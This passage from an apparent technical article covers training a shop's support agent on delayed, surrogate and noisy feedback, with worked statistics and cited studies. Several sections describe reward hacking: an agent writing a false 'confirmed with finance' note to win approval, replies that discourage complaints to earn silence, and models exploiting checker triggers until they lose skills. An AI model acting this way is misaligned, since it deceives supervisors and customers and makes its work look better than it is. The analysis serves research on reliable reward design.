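SRE did best throughout, but how memory compared with weight updates depended on the type of work. In research, even single-attempt training did far better than both memory methods. In office work, CASCADE did slightly better than single-attempt training, and SRE led CASCADE by only 1.2 points on new tasks.

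Using a small model may also hurt memory methods more than weight training. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-9B opened its stored procedures in fewer than 1% of tasks, regardless of who had written them. The stronger GLM-5.2 opened procedures it had written itself in 80% of tasks and scored 87.5, compared with 81.1 without any procedures. Tan and colleagues didn't train GLM-5.2's weights, so these results don't show that notes are the worse choice for an operator with a strong model.

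SRE took about a third longer to run than single-attempt training. When single-attempt training got twice as many updates, to make the amount of computation comparable, its research score rose to 38.4, below SRE's 41.2. The number of extra attempts mattered more. SRE scored 33.9 with three and 36.5 with five, both below ordinary single-attempt training. Self-distillation on the user's feedback, applied to the same seven attempts, reached only 26.1, which suggests that the method's success with short chat replies may not extend to long tasks.

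Tan and colleagues also tested imperfect feedback over 320 research tasks. SRE scored 29.0 when 80% of the comments were deliberately misleading, and 29.1 when users gave a score without a comment. It scored 28.2 without any user feedback and 21.3 before training. Misleading comments removed most of the benefit of feedback but did no obvious harm. However, the experimenters changed only the comments and left every score correct, so this result may not hold for real customers. A customer who wrongly believes she is owed a refund will usually give a low score as well as a misleading comment.

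In another test, SRE still improved on the untrained agent even though half the feedback was missing. But the program withheld that feedback at random. In real use, whether feedback arrives depends on the customer, the product and the quality of the work, so a whole class of failures can go unreported.

A larger Gemma model with a hidden list of criteria played the user in all these tests, and in the main experiments it judged every task. The shop gets about 80 ratings a month. SRE showed almost no improvement on research tasks after 100 judgements, and gained 11 points after 300. If the shop's agent learned at the same rate, it would need more than five weeks of ratings to improve noticeably and almost four months to gain 11 points. The agent's extra attempts would also be less informative than in DEAL. The program can copy a folder of files, but if the agent drafted seven more replies about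 a late refund, no customer would answer them.

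## Feedback that arrives late

On 1 March the shop's agent closes a ticket by telling a customer that her refund is on its way. On 20 March she reopens it because no money has come. Until then, the ticket had looked like a success. Her message doesn't show what went wrong, since the agent took thirty steps on the ticket, from reading her order to choosing its closing sentence. A trainer therefore has to decide what to believe about a ticket before its outcome is known, and then which of the agent's steps the outcome should count against. Solving one of these problems does little to solve the other.

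### Too early to tell

Suppose that 20% of tickets eventually reopen, after a delay that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days. Under this distribution, a ticket that is going to reopen has the same chance of doing so each day, however long it has already stayed closed. The share of all tickets that have reopened by day 5 is

$$0.2 \times (1 - e^{-5/10}) \approx 7.9\%$$

A shop that counted on day 5 would put its failure rate at under 8%, less than half the real figure. Among the tickets still closed on that day, the chance of a later reopening is

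$$P(\text{reopens later} \mid \text{closed on day 5}) = \frac{0.2\,e^{-0.5}}{0.8 + 0.2\,e^{-0.5}} \approx 13\%$$

This falls to about 6% by day 14 and 1% by day 30. A three-day wait like Zendesk's would catch only about a quarter of the reopenings in this example.

Counting early also distorts comparisons. If the shop installs a new version of the agent and compares that version's five-day-old tickets with the previous version's month-old ones, it will find reopening rates of 8% and 19%, even if the two versions are equally good.

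The calculation comes from online advertising, where the late event is a purchase after a click. Chapelle described the model in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), because some purchases came up to a month after the advertisement. Advertisers have the shop's problem in reverse. As *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) points out, they never observe a refusal, only a user who hasn't bought anything yet. Chapelle's model has one part for whether the event will ever happen and another for when. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out its likelihood, which in the shop's terms is

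$$\prod_{i\ \text{reopened}} p_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i d_i} \prod_{i\ \text{still closed}} \big[\,1 - p_i + p_i e^{-\lambda_i a_i}\,\big]$$

Here p_i is the chance that ticket i ever reopens, 1/λ_i is its expected delay if it does, d_i is the delay the shop observed, and a_i is the age of a ticket that is still closed. Both p_i and λ_i depend on features of the ticket, such as the product. The bracket adds the probability that the ticket will never reopen to the probability that it will but hasn't yet. A trainer can use the result much as ImplicitRM uses silence, by counting a five-day-old closed ticket as 87% of a success and 13% of a failure.

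Safari and colleagues found this likelihood slow to maximise and proposed a shortcut. The program first treats every current status as final, then corrects for the events still to come. If all the tickets are five days old, the correction divides the observed 7.9% by 39.3%, the share of reopenings that should have happened by then, which gives back 20%. But this works only if the shop knows the delay. If the mean delay is really 20 days and the shop assumes 10, it observes 4.4% on day 5 and corrects this to 11%, not 20%.

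The assumption that delays follow an exponential distribution can also be wrong. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, note that real delays are often periodic and differ from case to case. A customer with a missing refund may notice only when her monthly card statement arrives, while one whose dishwasher still leaks will know after the next wash. Their model learns the distribution of delays from the data, and it predicted purchases better than the exponential model on a real advertising data set. Such models still can't help with events outside the observation window. If the agent starts telling customers to allow six weeks for a refund, a shop that stops watching after 30 days will record fewer failures.

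### What waiting costs a learner

While the shop waits, its agent keeps answering customers. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that the delay adds to the learner's regret, its loss relative to the best single action, by an amount that depends on whether the world stays the same.

In a stable (*stochastic*) environment, each action has a fixed average result. It then doesn't matter which ticket a piece of feedback came from, so a learner can store late results by action and use them when they arrive. Delay adds at most

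$$\sum_i \Delta_i\, G_i$$

to its regret, where Δ_i is how much worse action i is than the best one, and G_i is the largest number of results for that action that are outstanding at any one time. With a delay of 14 days, the shop has about 460 results outstanding. If the agent is choosing between two replies and one fails 10 percentage points more often, the delay costs at most 0.1 × 460 = 46 extra failures. The shop pays this once, whether it runs the agent for one year or ten.

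In an *adversarial* environment, results can change in any way at all, and last month's feedback may be about conditions that no longer hold. The method that Joulani and colleagues analyse for this case runs several copies of the learner. Each copy takes a new ticket only after it has received the result of its last one. With G results outstanding, the learner needs G + 1 copies, and each sees only a fraction of the n tickets. If one copy without delay would have regret c√n, the total is

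$$(G+1)\, c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{G+1}} = \sqrt{G+1}\; c\sqrt{n}$$

so 460 outstanding results multiply the bound by about 21. Joulani and colleagues could show that this multiplication was unavoidable only when the learner also finds out how the other actions would have done. The shop finds out only about the reply it sent. For that case, Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, give the best achievable regret as roughly √(KT) + √D, where K is the number of actions, T the number of tickets and D the sum of all the delays, counted in tickets. The cost of delay is therefore an added term here too, but one that keeps growing. For two replies and a delay of 460 tickets, it is about 15 times as large as the other term, so the refinement is little comfort to the shop.

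A real shop lies between these extremes, with stable weeks and then a new product or a change in warranty terms. The algorithm of Schlisselberg and colleagues starts by assuming stability. It checks this by retrying rejected actions, though less and less often, and switches to the cautious method if their results no longer fit that assumption.

The stable result also assumes that delays don't depend on outcomes. Raw reopenings break this assumption, because failures are reported and successes never are. The assumption holds if the shop labels every ticket after exactly 30 days, since all delays are then equal, but the agent always learns from month-old work.

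### Early measurements in place of late outcomes

Some outcomes take too long to wait for. The shop may care most about whether a customer buys from it again within a year, and by then it will have replaced the agent many times. It could instead use a *surrogate*, an early measurement that stands in for the later outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early measurements into one. Their method needs two sets of data. One is an experiment with the new treatment, for which only early measurements exist so far. The other is a set of older records with both early measurements and final outcomes. From the older records they estimate

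$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\; X = x\,]$$

where Y is the late outcome, S the early measurements and X what was known about the person beforehand. This is the *surrogate index*. The estimated long-term effect of the treatment is the average index among people who received it minus the average among those who didn't.

The estimate is correct under three conditions. First, assignment to the treatment has to be random, or as good as random given X. Second, the early measurements have to capture the whole effect, so that once they are known, knowing who was treated doesn't help predict the outcome. This condition is called *surrogacy*. Third, early and late results have to be related in the experiment as they were in the older records. Athey and colleagues prove that no one can tell from the two data sets whether these conditions hold.

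Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of employment records. They hid the later outcomes for one location, Riverside, and predicted them from early results there and complete records from three other places. With six quarters of early data, their estimate came close to the nine-year effect on employment, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate. The estimate is more precise because it leaves out chance variation in later outcomes that is unrelated to the early results. Since the method's conditions can't be checked each time, they propose a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies of the same kind of programme.

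Now suppose the shop uses silence in the first five days as its surrogate. In last year's records, 60% of customers who stayed silent bought again, compared with 30% of those who wrote back. The agent then starts ending its replies with "This matter is now closed." Out of every 100 customers, ten who would have written back now give up, and none of those ten buys again.

| Per 100 customers | Old wording | New wording, predicted by the index | New wording, actual |
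|---|---|---|---|
| Silent for five days | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Silent customers who buy again | 48 | 54 | 48 |
| Write back | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Customers who write back and buy again | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| All who buy again | 54 | 57 | 51 |

The surrogate improves by ten points and the index predicts three more returning customers, but three fewer return. Surrogacy has failed because the link between silence and returning depends on the wording. 60% of silent customers came back under the old wording, and 53% did under the new. Statisticians call this reversal the *surrogate paradox*.

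The problem can arise even if a treatment works entirely through the surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a hidden cause of both the early and the late result biases the index. For example, customers who already like the shop may complain less and buy more. The gap between 60% and 30% would then partly reflect who those customers were, and getting an annoyed customer to stop complaining wouldn't make her loyal.

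### Why training breaks a surrogate

In last year's records, silence usually followed a solved problem, because nothing rewarded the agent for silence. Once silence is the reward, training raises the probability of any reply that silence tends to follow, and a reply that discourages the customer from writing earns the same reward as one that solves the problem. The agent is likely to come across discouraging replies more often, because they take only one sentence, while a solution may take a refund and three checks of the payment system. Training then changes the relation between silence and loyalty on which the index depends.

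In an advertising example from Athey and colleagues, clicks predict purchases when the advertisements in the records were informative, but not when the new advertisement is clickbait. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities, calls this metric gaming. For example, a team might notice that users active on day 7 are also active on day 60, then send everyone a notification every seven days.

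The workshop's participants nevertheless thought such reversals were rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Participants also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, an early reading of the outcome itself. But the exceptions they listed include changes to content quality, the kind closest to what an agent's training changes. When Facebook removed some of its filters against clickbait and similar pages for a random group of users, those users were more active after one month but less active after two years. YouTube lost 0.5% of viewing time in the first three weeks after demoting sensational videos, but had gained viewing time by the third month.

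The 95% figure is also less reassuring for agents than for Netflix. It covers changes that people designed and tested once each. Training makes thousands of small changes and keeps them because they raise the early measurement, so it will produce exceptions much more often than a product team would. There is some evidence on using a surrogate to choose actions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applied the surrogate index to price discounts for subscribers, on the assumption that discounts affect later revenue only through early behaviour such as how much people read or watch. Sigerson and colleagues cite a comparison in which policies learned from an index did about as well as those learned from the real long-term outcome, but it was too small to rule out a substantial difference.

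More measurements help when they cover different routes to the outcome. Athey and colleagues suggest adding time spent on the seller's website to clicks, because clickbait raises only the clicks. The shop could add whether the refund was paid. Cursor's measures of its coding model include whether the agent's edits persist in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Jackson and colleagues report that real-time training raised edit persistence by 2.28% and lowered dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. Even together, these two measures can miss a bug, because an edit can persist when nobody has found the bug in it.

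The only way to measure the gap is to wait for real outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a long-running experiment in which a random group of users keeps the old version. This is hard for a small business. If the shop kept 5% of a year's 12,000 tickets on the old agent, the 95% margin of error on the difference in returning customers would be about 4 points, too wide to detect a 3-point loss. With half the tickets on each agent, the margin would be under 2 points. The shop would also be retraining the new agent throughout the year, so the experiment would measure the effect of a series of versions.

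### Which step was responsible?

When a customer reopens a ticket that an agent handled in thirty steps, the trainer knows the outcome but not its cause. GRPO computes one advantage for the whole output and applies it to all thirty steps. If the mistake was confirming a refund without checking the payment record, training also makes the other twenty-nine steps less likely.

Over many tickets this cancels out, because sound steps also occur in successful runs, but it takes a long time. Suppose half of all runs succeed, and one choice changes the success rate by 2 percentage points. If n runs divide equally between the two options, the standard error of the difference is about 1/√n. The shop needs 10,000 runs, or ten months of tickets, before the effect is twice its standard error.

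Longer tasks make this worse. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer, Cursor's coding model, currently gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be rarer but "crisper", since the user will be judging a finished result. It will show more clearly whether the work was good, but give less detail about why. It may also accumulate very slowly. Tan and colleagues' agent needed 300 judgements to gain 11 points, and an agent that finished one task each working day would need more than a year to collect that many from a single operator.

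One remedy is to redistribute the final reward over the steps. A second model predicts, after each step, how likely the run is to end well, and each step gets the change in that prediction:

$$c_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t-1})$$

where h_t is everything that has happened up to step t, and V is the predicted chance of success. The figures below are invented.

| Event | Predicted chance of success afterwards | Credit |
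|---|---|---|
| Ticket arrives | 70% | – |
| Agent reads the order | 72% | +0.02 |
| Agent finds the refund request | 80% | +0.08 |
| Agent confirms the refund without checking the payment record | 45% | −0.35 |
| Agent closes the ticket politely | 45% | 0 |
| Customer reopens the ticket | 0% | −0.45 |

The credits add up to −0.70, the difference between the outcome and the first prediction, because the predictions in between cancel out. So the agent can't raise the total by adding pointless steps. The last −0.45 is the part of the failure that the model didn't predict at any step, and a trainer can leave it out.

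The scores depend on how good the predictions are. If the agent usually apologises after something has gone wrong, a crude model may learn that apologies precede reopened tickets and penalise the apology. A useful check can also get a bad score when it turns up bad news, such as a lost parcel. This should average out across many tickets, since the same check often turns up good news, but it adds noise to the score for any one ticket. The model also has to learn from finished runs, so it needs the late outcomes, which were already scarce.

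Another approach is to score each step by what happened immediately after it. OpenClaw-RL's judge does this for agents that use a terminal, a graphical interface or other tools, and training combines its scores with the final result. Wang and colleagues report that such signals are especially valuable in long tasks, where a final reward alone gives the agent too little to learn from. But a step score is still a surrogate. A command that refunds £500 instead of £50 runs without error, so it can still score well. If every successful step earns a point, an agent can also collect points by looking up the same order ten times. Redistribution would have prevented this.

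### Hints at the faulty step

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way of correcting one step inside a long training run. Composer's runs can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single bad action among hundreds has almost no effect on the final reward. In Cursor's example, the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found", and carries on successfully, so the run still earns a good reward.

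Cursor's trainers insert a short hint into the context just before the mistake. If the model tried to call an unavailable tool, for example, the hint lists the available ones. As in OpenClaw-RL, the model with the hint acts as the teacher, and it gives the unavailable tool a lower probability and a valid replacement a higher one. Training applies the correction to that turn only, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole run. Cursor also used this method to correct coding style and the way the model communicates.

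Cursor published no comparison of training with and without the hints. Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor, so its better results are only weak evidence for this method. The closest controlled evidence is Kara and Ersoy's small mathematics experiment, in which feedback that rewrote only the faulty step worked better than a complete reference solution or a right-or-wrong reward. Tan and colleagues got poor results from self-distillation on longer tasks, but their feedback addressed the finished work rather than a particular step.

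The hint also has to go in the right place, and the method doesn't find that place. "Tool not found" appears directly after the action that caused it, but a complaint about a missing refund arrives nineteen days later, so a person or another model must first search the thirty steps for the unchecked payment record.

### Matching a late event to a decision

Before anyone can look for the faulty step, the shop has to know which ticket a late event is about. The customer may have had three tickets since January, and she may write from a different address. Iscan (2026), in *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents*, describes explicit rules for a similar problem. The system stores earlier bugs and their fixes, and a coding agent searches it when something breaks. Whether the retrieved fix was any use may become clear only later, when someone records a verified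 solution. The system links that record to an earlier search as follows:

- If the record includes the search's identification number, the system links the two with a confidence of 1.00.
- If it doesn't, the system picks the most compatible recent search, judging by the session, the project and the kind of problem, with a confidence of 0.75.
- If no recent search is compatible, it makes no link, and the system learns nothing from the event.

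A retrieved memory earns a reward of 1 for a verified fix, −1 if it turns out to be wrong, and 0.35 if the developer merely accepts the suggestion. The system records each link only once, so one resolution can't count as two successes.

The confidence weights each reward in a memory's average. If a memory has one confirmed failure and one guessed success with a confidence of 0.75, its average reward is roughly (−1 + 0.75)/1.75, or −0.14, whereas equal weights would give 0. A wrong guess counts for less than a confirmed link but still pulls the average the wrong way. The 0.75 is a fixed setting, not a measured share of correct links. An operator could measure that share by hiding the identification numbers from some records and checking how often the system guesses the right search.

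Iscan calls the procedure an approximation and warns that it can credit a delayed reward to the wrong decision. On a 200-case test, the complete system made the expected decision in 80.0% of cases, the same as the version with fixed rules. The scores matched by design, because the learned part only recorded what it would have done. The paper is therefore evidence that an operator can keep an orderly record of late feedback, but it does not show whether an agent improves by learning from it.

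The easiest improvement for the shop is to put a ticket number on every message, refund and return label, so that it less often has to guess which ticket each one belongs to. The shop should also store the agent's steps, the notes in its prompt and the model version.

A correctly matched event may still concern a model that no longer exists. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, and at that pace feedback that takes 14 days is 67 versions old. Jackson and colleagues try to train only on data from the current model, because older data make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The standard correction multiplies each old result by

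$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(y \mid x)}$$

the probability that the current model would write reply y to ticket x, divided by the probability that the old one had. If the old version wrote the false promise 20% of the time and the current one does so 2% of the time, the complaint counts a tenth as much. When the ratio is large, a single old ticket can dominate an update, as a silent ticket with a tiny chance of selection can dominate an audit. The shop can calculate the ratio only if it stored the old probability when the agent wrote the reply. A written correction is less perishable: "check the payment record before confirming a refund" can go into the agent's notes whichever version made the mistake.

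## Feedback that is wrong or contradictory

Feedback can be wrong even when it arrives promptly and is matched to the right ticket. The owner of the 14-month-old dishwasher complained about a correct refusal, and a supervisor in a hurry may approve a reply that promises a refund nobody has paid. Feedback can also conflict without anyone being mistaken, as when one supervisor deletes the apology that another always adds. Collecting more ratings corrects some kinds of error but can make others worse, and it can't settle what the shop wants.

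### Learning from a supervisor who makes mistakes

Suppose a supervisor approves 90% of the agent's good tickets and 40% of its bad ones. The trainer gives a reward of 1 for an approval and 0 otherwise, so good work earns 0.9 on average and bad work earns 0.4. The difference is *Youden's J*:

$$J = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{good}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{bad}) = 0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$$

A bad ticket that earns the reward is a *false positive*, and a good ticket that doesn't is a *false negative*. J is 1 for a perfect supervisor and 0 for one who tosses a coin.

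Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens when GRPO trains on such a reward. If a share q of all attempts earns the reward, its standard deviation is √(q(1−q)). GRPO divides by this number, so the average advantage of good work exceeds that of bad work by

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

In the shop, 70% of tickets are good, so q is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75 and the gap is about 1.15. A perfect supervisor would produce a gap of 2.18. Training on this supervisor's approvals therefore still favours good work, with about half the force. If p is the share of bad work and η sets the size of each training step, p changes over time as

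$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor after the minus sign except J is positive, so bad work becomes less common if J is above zero, stays equally common if J is zero, and becomes more common if J is below zero. Silence is a weak but usable reward by this measure. It follows 99% of the shop's good tickets and 80% of its bad ones, which gives a J of 0.19.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model to write Python programs and randomly flipping the checker's verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems on its first attempt.

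| Correct programs that earned the reward | Faulty programs that earned the reward | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. The theory also predicts that the noisy runs with a positive J would eventually catch up with the clean one, but training stopped too early to test this. The experiment left out the KL penalty. With a penalty, the model settles where the push from the reward balances the pull towards its starting point. A lower J moves that balance closer to the start, so noise lowers the final quality as well as the speed of learning.

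In the two runs with a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Based on the formula for the gap, the reason may be that the model rarely succeeded at first. A checker with only false negatives therefore gave very few rewards, and GRPO divided by a small number, which widened the gap. The initial gap was about 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives. For an agent that already handles 70% of its tickets well, the order reverses, with a gap of 0.7 for only false negatives and 1.0 for only false positives. Random false positives are therefore not always worse than random false negatives, and the stronger reason to worry about false positives is that an agent can learn to cause them.

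### A note that wins approval for bad work

So far, every bad ticket has had a 40% chance of approval, whatever it contained. Now suppose the agent sometimes writes "I have confirmed this payment with finance" when it hasn't. The supervisor finds this note reassuring and approves 95% of the bad tickets that contain it. At first, the note appears in 1% of bad tickets.

| Kind of work | Share of tickets at first | Approval rate | Average advantage at first |
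|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70% | 90% | +0.34 |
| Bad, without the note | 29.7% | 40% | −0.81 |
| Bad, with the note | 0.3% | 95% | +0.46 |

Over all tickets, J is still 0.49, so somebody who audited the supervisor's approvals would hardly notice the note's effect. But the supervisor would approve 95% of tickets from an agent that produced only bad work with the note, compared with 90% from a faultless agent. If training moves the agent entirely to bad work with the note, the approval rate will climb from 75% to 95% while the work gets worse, and J will fall to 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05.

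Rad and colleagues' equation still gives the right direction at that point if somebody measures J again. The first measurement doesn't predict later ones because the supervisor's error rate depends on what the agent writes. How soon the agent adopts the note depends on how often it tries adding it. The damage also depends on whether the note fits good work. If the agent could add the note to good tickets and win approval for 95% of them too, J would be zero, and the agent would stop improving but wouldn't be pushed towards bad work.

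### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of wrong rewards in language model training and similarly concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that the model can neither trigger nor avoid tend to lower its accuracy gradually. The dangerous ones are *exploitable errors*, false positives that the model can learn to trigger, which can halt progress or destroy a skill even if they are rare at first.

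The clearest evidence comes from a controlled experiment by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can always check, then planted faults in the program. In one version, the checker rewarded any answer that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that the model solved 85.6% of problems after training with an accurate checker, 64.3% when the rewarded word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

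The two words came with different ways of answering. The model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then did the sum correctly. It stopped improving only because nearly every answer now received the reward, which left no differences in reward to learn from. When the rewarded word was "python", the model wrote something that looked like a Python program, didn't run it, and made up the output. Training reinforced this whole pattern, and the model lost the ability to add.

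To measure the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,A^*(y) \;\big|\; y \text{ contains } t\,\big]$$

Here A*(y) is the advantage that answer y would have with an accurate checker, and C is the average of A*(y) over answers that contain the trigger. C is positive if answers with the trigger are usually better than average. The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases and found the following pattern.

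| | Answers with the phrase are better than average | Answers with the phrase are worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase common at the start | Learning stalls early | The skill collapses |
| Phrase rare at the start | The phrase can spread, and learning stalls | The phrase usually dies out |

The shop's note belongs on the right side of this table if the agent writes it instead of checking. In that case, whether the note spreads depends largely on how common it is when training begins. A supervisor's bias toward warm greetings would probably do less harm, because a reply can be both warm and correct.

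A checker that makes fewer mistakes can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, above or below, with a checker that accepted near misses on one side only. The one-sided checker rewarded strictly fewer wrong answers, yet training on it gave worse results, probably because it pushed the model's answers steadily in that direction. Customer feedback may be one-sided in the same way, since customers will complain about a refund that is too small but perhaps not about one that is too large.

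False negatives did less harm. In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that confused the checker's language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. An operator may still dislike how an agent avoids an unfair rejection. And if a supervisor rejected every warranty ticket, the agent would learn nothing about warranties.

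Models also find exploitable errors that nobody planted. In one case that Gupta and Joshi collected, an AI judge tended to approve answers with a thoughtful-sounding opening. After a model was trained on the judge's verdicts, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten mathematics training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In contrast, a set of programming tests that let some faulty programs through raised the training reward without affecting accuracy on new problems. The share of these false passes didn't grow during training, which suggests that the model never learned to exploit the tests.

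### How much random error can training absorb?

The harm random errors do depends on how they are distributed. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on programming problems with eight attempts at each. In one condition they inverted the test results for all eight attempts at a problem together, and in another they inverted the results for individual attempts.

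Suppose four drafts are all good and each deserves a reward of 1. Inverting all four rewards does no harm, because equal rewards give every draft an advantage of zero. Inverting only one gives that draft an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58, even though all four are equally good. When the drafts deserve different rewards, inverting the whole group reverses the sign of each advantage. If this happens with probability f, the expected advantage is 1 − 2f times the correct one, so training still moves the model in the right direction on average as long as f is below one half.

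The results fit this account. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the rewards for 20% of whole groups, the main model scored within one point of the 89.0 it reached with correct rewards. At 30% the score was two points lower, and at 40% it fell much further. With 10% of rewards inverted, the best score was 89.1 when the errors covered whole groups and 86.4 when they covered single attempts. These differences come from a few runs on only 90 test problems, so the ordering of the scores is more reliable than the exact gaps. The lower score for single attempts is a concern for deployed agents because they make one attempt at each task, so a supervisor's mistake affects only that attempt.

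Tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards inverted for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were inverted, although its J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. In another study, completely random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21 points, although J predicts no gain. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The model may have seen the test before, since it could reconstruct more than half of the problems from the first 60% of their text, or the training method may have strengthened habits it already had. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the reported tolerance may reflect Qwen more than language models in general.

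### From automatic checkers to people

Almost all of this evidence concerns answer checkers, software tests and AI judges. J can be calculated for a supervisor too, because it depends only on how often she approves good work and how often she approves bad work. The error rates that a model tolerated in the experiments are much less likely to apply to a supervisor's feedback.

A supervisor's mistakes probably follow a pattern. She can see a rude sentence in the draft, but she has to open the payment system to notice an unpaid refund, so on a busy day she will miss more unpaid refunds. Unlike a fixed program, she can also learn. After reading the same reassuring note on fifty tickets, she may check one and stop believing the note. But habit makes her less careful, as it did Anthropic's testers, who blocked fewer dangerous commands as the session went on.

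An agent that gets 80 ratings a month also has few chances to discover what fools its raters. But this protection disappears if the shop trains a reward model on the ratings. The reward model will learn the supervisor's bias toward the note and make the same mistake every time. The agent can also try thousands of drafts on it overnight. The shop then has an automatic checker, so the experiments on exploitable errors apply directly.

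### Estimating reliability without an answer key

To calculate J, somebody has to know which tickets were good. With several reviewers, the shop can sometimes manage without this knowledge. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla judge the same tickets, that each is right equally often on good and bad ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Two reviewers who are right with probabilities a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

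$$2\,P(\text{agree}) - 1 = (2a-1)(2b-1)$$

Each factor on the right is one reviewer's J. If Ana and Ben agree on 74% of tickets, Ana and Carla on 66%, and Ben and Carla on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of Ana's J, 0.64. Her J is 0.8, so she is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for Ben and 70% for Carla. The agreement rates would be the same if the three were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the shop also has to assume that its reviewers are usually right.

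The general method dates from 1979. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene developed it to estimate patients' true answers from the answers on record. It gives each reviewer one approval rate for good work and another for bad work, and alternates between two steps. First, it uses the current rates to calculate how likely each ticket is to be good:

$$P(\text{good} \mid z_1,\dots,z_M) \propto P(\text{good})\prod_{m=1}^{M} P(z_m \mid \text{good})$$

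where z_m is the verdict of reviewer m, with a matching expression for bad tickets. Then it recalculates every reviewer's rates, counting a ticket that is 40% likely to be good as 0.4 of a good ticket and 0.6 of a bad one. It repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose two supervisors each approve 90% of good tickets and 40% of bad ones, while a third approves 95% of good tickets and 10% of bad ones. The first two approve a ticket and the third rejects it. If 70% of all tickets are good, the weights are 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.028 for good and 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.043 for bad, so the ticket has a 40% chance of being good. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method over majority voting when raters have different patterns of error.

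According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), the method assumes that each rater behaves consistently and that, given the true answer, the raters' errors are independent. The reassuring note breaks the second assumption because it can mislead all three supervisors in the same way. The method then treats their agreement as proof that they are reliable. AI judges also share many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

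The method also assumes that every ticket has one true answer. Suppose Ana and Ben want short replies and Carla wants complete ones, so she rejects whatever they approve and vice versa. The method will estimate Carla's J as −1 and treat each of her approvals as strong evidence that a reply is bad. A variant called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* also describes, adds a difficulty parameter for each item. If the reviewers disagreed only about replies with an apology, GLAD could wrongly rate those replies as difficult cases.

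The shop can learn more by showing each reviewer some tickets twice, a few weeks apart. A careless reviewer will often contradict herself, but Carla won't. Neither will a reviewer who is wrong about the length of the warranty, so the shop still has to ask reviewers for their reasons.

### What pooled comparisons add up to

Developers often train one reward model on comparisons from many people without recording who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the person's department. The paper proves that, with enough data and every pair of options compared equally often, the reward model ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

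The proof is short. The usual reward model gives option a a score u(a) and predicts that a beats b with probability 1/(1 + e^{u(b)−u(a)}). Leaving aside a small term that keeps the scores finite, the scores fit the data best when, for every option,

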